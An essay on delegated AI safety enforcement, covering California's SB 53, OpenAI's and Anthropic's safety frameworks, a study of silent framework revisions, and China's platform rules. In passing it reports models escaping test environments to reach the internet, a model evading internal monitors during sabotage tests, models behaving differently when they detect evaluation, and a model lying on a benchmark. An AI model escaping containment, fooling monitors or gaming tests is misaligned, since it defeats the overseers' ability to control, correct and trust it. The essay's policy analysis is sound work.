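# Making frontier AI developers enforce their own safety rules

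## What it means to make a company enforce its own safety rules

Delegated enforcement is a legal arrangement in which a company must apply and police a public rule, on itself or on its users, and the state can check and punish the company. Several governments now regulate large technology companies this way, including developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to have a "frontier AI framework", defined in the Act as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). The developer chooses the protocols, but it must "implement, and comply with" them, according to a California Legislature bill analysis, and publish the framework on its website. The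 state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of the Act, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the approach "very light-touch".

Most company safety frameworks have not been backed by law. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. China holds platforms responsible for the content that appears on them and generative AI services responsible for what they produce. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, and the EU's AI Act places comparable duties on developers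 of the most capable models. Making companies enforce their own safety rules succeeds only if it leads them to do safety work they would not otherwise have done, rather than only produce documents.

A company may have to police others, such as its users, customers or suppliers, or it may have to police itself. Many AI developers have to do both, but the incentives and theories differ between the two.

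### Policing others

An accountant who refuses to certify false accounts can stop a fraud without being a party to it. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. The state threatens to punish the accountant for certifying false accounts, and the accountant then does work that would otherwise fall to a public investigator. This depends on the wrongdoer needing something that the gatekeeper can refuse. It also helps that gatekeepers, according to *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers*, usually do not benefit from the misconduct. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* applies the idea to intermediaries that carry, host or index other people's content. A social network can delete a post, and a company that serves an AI model over the internet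 can close the account of a user who wants help with a weapon.

Auditors and lawyers are weakened as gatekeepers because their clients pay them and can take their business elsewhere. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a newer arrangement that reverses this dependence. Over two decades, American agencies have used rules, guidance and court orders to make the country's largest firms police smaller ones. Facebook has to monitor how app developers protect private data, American Express has to watch debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices, and BP must audit the operators of offshore oil platforms. The large firm writes a right of inspection into its contracts and pressures or punishes partners that break the law. The enforcer is usually the customer, and its main sanction, ending the relationship, can devastate the other company.

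Neither version is automatically justified. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that the state should hold gatekeepers liable, in addition to the wrongdoers and their firms, only where the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. That standard is demanding, but online services probably meet it more easily than auditors do, because their users are numerous, often anonymous and sometimes abroad, and only the service can see all of them.

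### Policing oneself

Little of this applies to a company that polices itself. A developer that skips a safety test saves money and releases its product sooner, so it benefits from the misconduct it has a duty to prevent. Something other than a lack of self-interest must therefore make it follow its rules.

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposes that the government compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Braithwaite thought detailed government rules were slow, costly and hostile to innovation, and that trusting companies to regulate themselves was naive. A regulator would approve the company's rules or send them back as too lax, and citizens' groups could comment at that stage. It would be illegal for the company to break its own rules. The company would set up an independent inspection group at its own expense, and government inspectors would mostly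 check that the group was independent and tough. If management overruled the group, the compliance director would have to tell the regulator or face criminal liability.

Braithwaite uses corporate accounting as an example. Many laws require "true and fair" accounts, but the phrase is so vague that a defendant can always find an eminent accountant to defend its practice. A single detailed code would be enforceable, but it could not suit both a backyard business and a transnational bank. If each company writes its own specific rules and a regulator ratifies them, a prosecutor only has to show that the company broke them. The same reasoning appeals to people who write AI laws. A breach of a duty to take "reasonable care" is hard to prosecute, but a prosecutor can check whether a developer ran a specific test it had promised to run before each release.

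*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types of rule a regulator can choose. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods, and performance-based rules prescribe results. Management-based rules prescribe planning: the firm must identify its hazards, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct failures. Under a rule of this type, each American meat and poultry plant must chart its production process, find the points where it can prevent contamination, set a limit for each, record whether production stays within the limits and plan what to do when it does not. Federal inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but they do not approve the plan in advance.

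Coglianese and Lazer recommend this tool where firms differ too widely or change too quickly for one technology to suit them all, and where the government cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Training and safeguarding methods change from one model to the next, and the harm that matters most is hard for even the developer to measure, so a regulator can hardly set a performance standard for it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

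The two models overlap, as Coglianese and Lazer note, but they differ on approval. Braithwaite's model requires the regulator to ratify the company's rules, while a management-based law may omit that step, as California's does. Both models differ from ordinary state regulation, in which officials write one rule for everybody and send inspectors to check compliance. They differ more sharply from voluntary self-regulation, in which a company can drop a rule once it becomes expensive. Braithwaite argued that a voluntary programme stops violations that cost the company money, violations that make no financial difference to it, and a few whose prevention pays off in the long run. Beyond those cases, management commonly ignores its own compliance staff. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash use the term "meta-regulator" for a government that responds to this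 problem by directing organisations to regulate themselves and keeping the power to oversee how well they do so.

### The chain of enforcement

Six steps connect a public goal to a safer product: a rule, a self-test, a safeguard, an outside check, a report and a penalty. The company and the state share control of every step, and how much each controls varies from law to law.

| Link | What the company controls | What the state controls |
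|---|---|---|
| Rule | Drafts the framework or policy, or decides what a broad legal phrase means for its product | Creates the duty to have a rule, sets any minimum content, and may approve or reject the draft |
| Self-test | Chooses and runs the tests, and holds the results | May prescribe topics or methods, demand the results, or run its own tests |
| Safeguard | Designs filters, access limits and security, and bans users | May order changes or block a release, where the law gives it that power |
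| Outside check | Usually chooses and pays the auditor, and decides how much access to offer | May require the audit, set conditions of independence, license the auditor or send inspectors |
| Report | Notices the incident, classifies it and writes the account | Sets thresholds and deadlines, demands documents and protects whistleblowers |
| Penalty | Disciplines staff, suppliers and users | Investigates, fines and sues |

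The company has the most power at the start of the chain, and the state has the most at the end. But the state can punish only what the earlier links reveal, and only if the standard is definite enough to break. For example, a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required Facebook to submit regular reports from an outside auditor but, in Van Loo's account, left the company's responsibilities towards app developers vague. When the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, described those requirements in its 2018 report, it referred to Facebook's own published policies. The rule, the audit and the report thus all relied largely on Facebook's own standard. The order was already in force when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica gained access to the data of millions of users.

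### The case for delegation

Companies have the knowledge, access and staff to enforce their own safety rules. Braithwaite, who interviewed more than 200 executives at fifty multinational companies, compared inspections at the Australian subsidiary of an American drug maker. Headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew the date. Company inspectors could also use tests that officials could not. One quality manager secretly gave the laboratory understrength samples to see whether staff would report the defect or record the strength as 100 per cent. In securities trading, the dealers' own association inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while the federal regulator inspected 5.5 per cent of non-member dealers the following year.

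The gap between the number of company compliance staff and government examiners has persisted. Van Loo reports that Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance staff in 2016, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks. In AI, the state has a further disadvantage because only the developer has the unreleased model.

The other argument for delegation is speed. A company can rewrite its own rule at once, whereas a rule for a whole industry has to survive objections from every type of firm, and officials fear that any exception will become a precedent. Braithwaite imagined the discovery of a new industrial carcinogen. Every firm would have to propose stricter rules immediately, and the willing majority would be following theirs while the regulator negotiated with the rest. For AI, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma",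 in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and delay may leave society exposed. Delegation offers a way around this dilemma because the law can set the duty now and let its content change as evidence comes in.

All this shows that companies can do the work, but not that they will, as Braithwaite conceded. The drug companies with the impressive inspectors were also among the more reputable ones. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the approach's results too unreliable for it to be the main means of environmental protection.

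### The case against

The most obvious objection is the conflict of interest. A developer whose own test reveals a danger has to pay for the delay and may lose ground to a rival whose tests were less demanding. Braithwaite's remedy was to require the compliance director to report being overruled. That protects an honest inspector from a reluctant management, but it doesn't help if nobody designed the test to find dangers.

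Vagueness makes the conflict worse. Companies will write rules that help them evade the spirit of the law, and their lawyers will spend longer on the drafts than any official can. Braithwaite admitted that this criticism has no satisfactory answer, and replied only that complex government rules have loopholes too. His proposal also made exceptions for some hazards, such as coal dust in mines, where he wanted a non-negotiable national limit and the closure of any mine that could not meet it. Approval by a regulator is also a weaker check than it sounds. Coal companies already had to submit dust-control plans, and about nine in ten simply filled in a questionnaire supplied by the agency. Braithwaite took this as a sign that approval need not be expensive, but it could equally mean that tailored rules had become a standard form.

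Making companies enforce rules also puts public power in private hands. A company can ban a user or cut off a supplier without holding a hearing or publishing its reasons. Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority", with little public participation in the rules and little prospect of court review. Braithwaite dismissed a similar worry about employees because companies discipline people anyway, and an elected government could at least veto the companies' policies. That is a fair reply when the government has a veto, but it is much weaker when the law doesn't require government approval.

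A deeper problem is that delegation is recommended when the government cannot measure results, and the government will then also struggle to see whether the company's planning has improved them. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that nobody can say precisely what "good management" is. Their argument requires only that officials can recognise an adequate plan and verify that the firm follows it, but it is in some doubt whether officials can do even that for frontier AI.

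### Telling safety work from paper compliance

Safety work means tests, safeguards, delays or product changes that a company would not otherwise have undertaken and that alter what a system does or who can use it. Paper compliance means documents and procedures that satisfy a legal duty without changing the product or the risk. A single law can produce both, sometimes in the same company.

Two bodies of theory give reasons to expect that much of companies' self-enforcement will exist only on paper. One comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to American civil rights law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts the starting point of Edelman's 1992 article. The Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what the word meant and measure their own compliance. Edelman wrote in a later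 research summary that they responded by creating internal structures that "serve as symbols of attention to law". An equal opportunity office may do real work, and Edelman treated its effect on employees as an open question, but its existence alone proves little. The same is true of an AI company's risk committee. Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) argued that judges came to accept the presence of these structures as evidence of compliance, so the employers' reading of the law became part of the law.

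In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power extended the suspicion to auditors. They seldom examine an activity directly, because that is expensive and takes expertise they may lack, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations therefore build systems that are easy to audit, and the audit reassures people whether or not the activity has improved. On Power's view, an outside check can merely add more paperwork to the organisation's own.

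Four tests help to separate the two outcomes in practice.

One test of enforcement is whether the product or its release changed. A delayed launch, a blocked capability or a closed account counts as a change. A longer risk report counts only if it led to such a change.

A food company would take some precautions without regulation, because it will not last if it poisons its customers. Coglianese and Lazer point to a middle group of improvements that would pay for themselves but that firms never look for, because searching for them looks like a poor investment. Massachusetts relies on such improvements in its toxic chemicals law, which requires factories to plan reductions but not to carry them out. A duty to plan can work when the improvements pay for themselves. When a safeguard costs the company more than it brings in, the state has to make the company carry out the plan as well, or the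 company will probably only write one.

Disclosure, the usual remedy for secrecy, lets outsiders assess simple systems but may not be enough for frontier models. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) contrasts a statistical tool for criminal sentencing, which any trained reviewer could assess if its owner disclosed the files, with frontier models that detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Rost argues that full access to such a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. The paper rests on one author's ratings of six cases and presents its patterns as hypotheses, but Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A developer may therefore test its model in good faith and still wrongly conclude that it is safe.

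One test of enforcement is whether violations have consequences. Braithwaite wanted government auditors to record how many violators each company had disciplined, and how severely. Those records can mislead. In one Federal Trade Commission lawsuit that Van Loo cites, a health care company had sent written reprimands to telemarketers who misbehaved, but its internal emails suggested that the reprimands may have been for show.

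## Safety rules written by the company and made binding by law

SB 53 does not require any official to approve a developer's safety framework, so the law's effect depends heavily on what companies choose to promise.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about each model, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

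The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover election manipulation or, on a plain reading, a cyberattack that a human hacker closely supervises.

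A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the review before a release or extensive internal use, the security of unreleased models, and the developer's response to incidents. For each topic, the developer must describe how it "approaches" the matter, but the Act doesn't set any thresholds or prescribe any tests or safeguards. For instance, a developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

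By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish a separate transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put all this in its system card, the document on capabilities and safety that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

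The Act's most distinctive provision lets the Attorney General seek a fine from a large developer that fails to "comply with its own frontier AI framework". The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted shortly before the Act took effect that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

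New York and Illinois have adopted much of California's design. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The laws differ mainly in oversight. New York adds an oversight office (Dunne, 2026), and Illinois adds an independent audit of the developer's safety practices. Illinois's governor signed that law in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first American law to require such audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Politics helps to explain why the three laws are so alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice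 had become law.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. It already had a Preparedness Framework, whose first version dates from December 2023. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new one applied relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI identifies the document as both its framework under the California law and its public summary for the EU's code of practice.

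The Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Three of the four have a table of three tiers. For example, a model reaches tier 2 for cyber offence if it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, and tier 3 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Harmful manipulation has no table because OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

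In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier in any category. The complaint centred on loss of control. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

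OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It had rated the models, but on the Preparedness Framework's scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates that model family High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so a rating under it cannot replace the missing one.

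Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear than the allegation suggests. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish tiers. It says that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. Its lawyers could argue that ratings on another scale count as such details. The Midas Project has a better argument from the Act itself, which requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. OpenAI committed to reviewing the tiers in each category before it accepts a risk. If it did so for Astra, it had a result on loss of control to summarise.

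The Astra system card contains a good deal of evidence on loss of control. OpenAI ran new evaluations of whether the model stays within its authorised scope, and found that it did so better than its predecessor. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a model reaches tier 2 for loss of control if it matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection" in a variety of evaluations. Readers of the card can't tell whether Astra's evasion was reliable enough to meet that standard, which OpenAI would have had to decide if it had published a tier.

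Meanwhile, OpenAI was doing real safety work on Astra. It attributed much of it to its Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards for such a capable model even inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially have access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. These measures changed the product and who could use it. OpenAI had introduced the first new controls after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and strengthened them when it realised Astra might be Critical. The incident and the voluntary framework therefore explain the work better than SB 53 does.

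The law may still apply indirectly to the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed it, the claim could be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But departing from the Preparedness Framework would not by itself breach the document that OpenAI has named as its SB 53 framework.

### Why vague promises are safer

Braithwaite pointed out that a specific promise is easy to prosecute. A developer that promises "appropriate" testing can defend almost anything it does. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for how much they must promise, so it gives their lawyers a reason to remove numbers and add qualifications. Under Braithwaite's proposal, the regulator could send a vague rule back to the company, but California's Attorney General can only sue over what the company wrote.

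OpenAI had faced the problem before it published the Frontier Governance Framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and it believed that this one could not. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, Gallagher objects that OpenAI, by its own account, has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that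 the wording was not ambiguous.

Three months later, OpenAI designated a new document as its framework under the law. The document includes phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable". This sequence is consistent with the incentive, but it doesn't show that the incentive was OpenAI's motive, since OpenAI also needed a document for the EU's code.

Anthropic had similarly separated its voluntary policy from its legally binding one before the law took effect. The voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy made detailed commitments to add safeguards or pause if a model became too capable. For SB 53, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which, according to Gallagher, defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. Even if that policy had been legally binding, SB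 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the new text and a justification.

Gallagher advocates stricter rules, but some of the essay's evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not believe that this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Still, a precise promise can distort how a company tests its models as well as how it drafts its rules, and a possible fine can only add to the pressure.

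When companies remove numerical limits from their safety rules, the public finds it harder to tell whether they are following them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anybody could see the conflict. Google, by contrast, had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it upgraded a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Asked about new evaluations, Google first answered that the existing ones applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. Nobody outside the company could determine whether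 it had kept its promise.

The duty to publish a report is easier to police because a missing report is easy to notice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* relayed the Midas Project's argument that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, may have broken the law by failing to meet that duty.

Competition adds to a company's incentive to promise less in its safety framework. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that writes such standards into its framework binds only itself, and its rivals can still promise less. OpenAI had already paid for the safeguards, so it is not surprising that it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

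### Evidence from the frameworks themselves

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the April 2025 version of the framework commits OpenAI to. It classifies the provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand action by OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee. It also compares the risks the framework covers with the 24 types of risk in an MIT database. On this reading, the framework requested some evaluation in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself) and demanded none. The chief executive could reject the advisory group's recommendations or make a decision without consulting it.

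Parts of this verdict are too harsh. OpenAI meant the framework for the most severe harms, so many of the 24 types were outside its scope. Coggins and colleagues also found no demands in it partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and a law like SB 53 can give it legal force. But such a law can't remove the chief executive's discretion. If a framework allows the chief executive to overrule the safety advisers, a company whose chief executive does so has still complied with it. This also matters for the newer Frontier Governance Framework, because it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for further detail on how OpenAI decides to deploy a model.

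A company can also change its promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this change an outsider can follow. AI companies promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks, and Zhu collected the public versions from twelve developers. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment, and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what the company would disclose. For eight of the pairs, the company had published its own account of the revision. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

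For 64 per cent of 392 material changes, a reader of the accounts would not learn what had happened to the affected commitment. The accounts left out 30 per cent of the changes altogether. For another 34 per cent, they mentioned the commitment, or the general class it belonged to, but not what had happened to it.

Across all twelve pairs, about 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a companion document or a non-binding section. That figure overstates the trend because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings made up slightly under half of all the changes. In their accounts of the changes, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and its example, doubling the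 2020–2024 rate of progress, gave outsiders a number to check. The company replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

The study's main weakness is its coding. Language models did much of the classification under Zhu's direction, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other models recoded a sample of fifty commitments, they put the share of unidentified changes at 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in Zhu's codes for the same sample. The disagreements were mostly about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general finding held when the other models did the coding.

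Zhu's data also allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Company accounts did not identify 60 per cent of material changes in the three earlier pairs and 67 per cent in the five later ones. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78 to 72 per cent. As Zhu acknowledges, these differences are little evidence of the law's effect, because there are so few pairs and different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. Among the two companies that appear in both periods, the share of unidentified changes rose from 56 to 67 per cent at Anthropic and fell from 75 to 48 per cent at Google DeepMind.

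Zhu traced Anthropic's voluntary policy, but SB 53 binds the company to a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to that framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them. It is too early to say whether the law has made frameworks stronger or weaker, and it will be harder to find out because the companies keep two documents.

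Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list each material change to their safety rules and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, which dropped the commitment to pause. Its account of that revision did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

### The defence: a law that produces evidence

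Supporters of SB 53 don't claim that it settles how safe a model should be. Their approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies contribute their expertise and publish more about their safety practices, and independent mechanisms check their claims.

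*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, so that later laws can rest on firmer evidence. The report anticipates such laws and calls on California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives the companies' reports, and one adviser to OpenAI.

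The Astra dispute gives this defence some support. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and without it the Midas Project would have had no published tiers to compare with the system card. Legislators can also learn from a vague framework what companies will commit to when nobody prescribes the content.

But evidence is useful to legislators only if they can compare and check it, and SB 53 does little to ensure that. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law produces "disclosure of intent"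 when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. In the Astra case, a small nonprofit did the checking using public documents, which can reveal a missing tier but not a badly designed test.

### California reconsiders who should write the rules

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set minimum standards for every AI company, instead of leaving that to the companies. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release, summarises the agency's report. The agency also recommended compulsory independent testing and verification from training through to deployment. It proposed powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the development of AI that designs its own successors. Newsom's office justified the changes by citing dozens of recent incidents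 in which models had escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. These are only proposals, and companies continue to write their own frameworks.

The order of the recommendations makes sense. Newsom has also told state agencies to speed up two new laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors, but an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will find that it complied. Gallagher makes this point about Anthropic's compliance framework and compares AI with financial accounting, where a specialist board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised on the California report, and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI. The government would define the outcomes, and competing government-licensed private bodies would work out the technical methods.

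Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report who now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This concern, which led legislators to delegate in the first place, is a serious problem for rules about how dangerous a model may be or which test should measure the danger, but a much smaller one for rules about form. California could require companies to state a result for every category of risk their frameworks cover, and to list every commitment that a revision weakens, without knowing where the right threshold lies. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to give Astra a tier for loss of control, and people could then have debated whether the tier was correct.

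## Making the company police its users: China's platform rules

California lets a developer decide what to promise and can fine it for breaking the promise. In China, the government publishes broad lists of content forbidden on online platforms and punishes a platform if its users post it. Under this doctrine, called *zhuti zeren*, or "primary responsibility", the platform has to find the content, remove it and deal with the person who posted it.

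### Where primary responsibility comes from

In 2000, China's first regulation on internet information services required providers to watch for illegal content and stop its spread as soon as they found it. From about 2014, as platforms became the main source of online information, officials began to stress this duty under the name "primary responsibility". President Xi Jinping told a symposium in 2016 that internet companies should bear this responsibility while regulators strengthened their supervision, and regulations on platform content have included it since 2017. Chinese newspapers and broadcasters have an official sponsor that answers for what they publish. The large social media companies are private and have no sponsor, but primary responsibility gives the state a comparable hold over them.

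Chinese law holds platforms to a stricter duty toward the government than toward the people their users harm. According to Xiao's study of Chinese platform law, public law obliges platforms to monitor what users post, but private law does not. If a post defames somebody, the platform generally owes damages only if it knew or should have known about the post, or ignored a proper complaint.

Five sets of rules contain most of the duties.

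| Rules | In force | What a platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 2017, amended 2026 | Stop banned information from spreading, delete it, keep records and report it to the authorities |
| Content rules of 2019 | March 2020 | Keep out illegal content and resist "undesirable" content; the rules also encourage it to display "positive" content prominently |
| Guidance on platform responsibility | September 2021 | Take responsibility for moderating everything it hosts, and censor more strictly |
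| Recommendation-algorithm rules | March 2022 | Avoid recommending content that could lead children into dangerous acts or addiction, monitor fraud against elderly people, and treat consumers and workers fairly |
| Deep-synthesis rules | January 2023 | Label AI-generated media, make face swaps and synthetic voices obvious where they might mislead, and keep out illegal content and fake news |

Many of the prohibitions are vague. The content rules tell platforms to resist "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch" (translated in Citizen Lab's *Missing Links*, 2023). The 2021 guidance called for a "clean cyberspace" (Xu, *China presses internet platforms to ramp up censorship as crackdown deepens*, 2021). Each company has to work out what such phrases mean for its own service. The 2023 generative AI measures extended the same responsibility to what a model writes.

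The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly raised penalties. They left the duties of network operators unchanged, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A company that fails to stop or delete banned information, keep records or report to the authorities faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, the state newspaper China Daily reports. In "particularly severe" cases, the fine ranges from 2 million yuan up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and the people directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. The previous maximum for content violations was 500,000 yuan. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that the amendments also added an article declaring state support for AI development.

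### From an instruction to a deleted post

Internal records from Weibo, a microblogging service similar to X, show how a company turns these duties into daily work. A former employee leaked the logs in which managers passed instructions to the censors on the next shift. According to China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*, the logs contain most of the censorship departments' internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014.

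The process may start with a specific order from a propaganda office, the police or the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. In March 2012, for example, Weibo users were arguing about a claim that a famous television host had become an American citizen. Once the claim was officially declared a rumour, managers told the censors to delete posts about it by "small users" and report "big users". Without an order, the company has to guess from the published prohibitions and what regulators have punished before.

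Software does the first round of filtering. A typical rule lists several keywords and blocks any text that contains all of them, so a rule for "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif" doesn't block a message that contains only two of them. Moderators handle what the software can't. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Liu, 2026) follows a moderator who began training at Weibo in 2011. Moderators can delete a post or make it "secret", so that only its author can see it.

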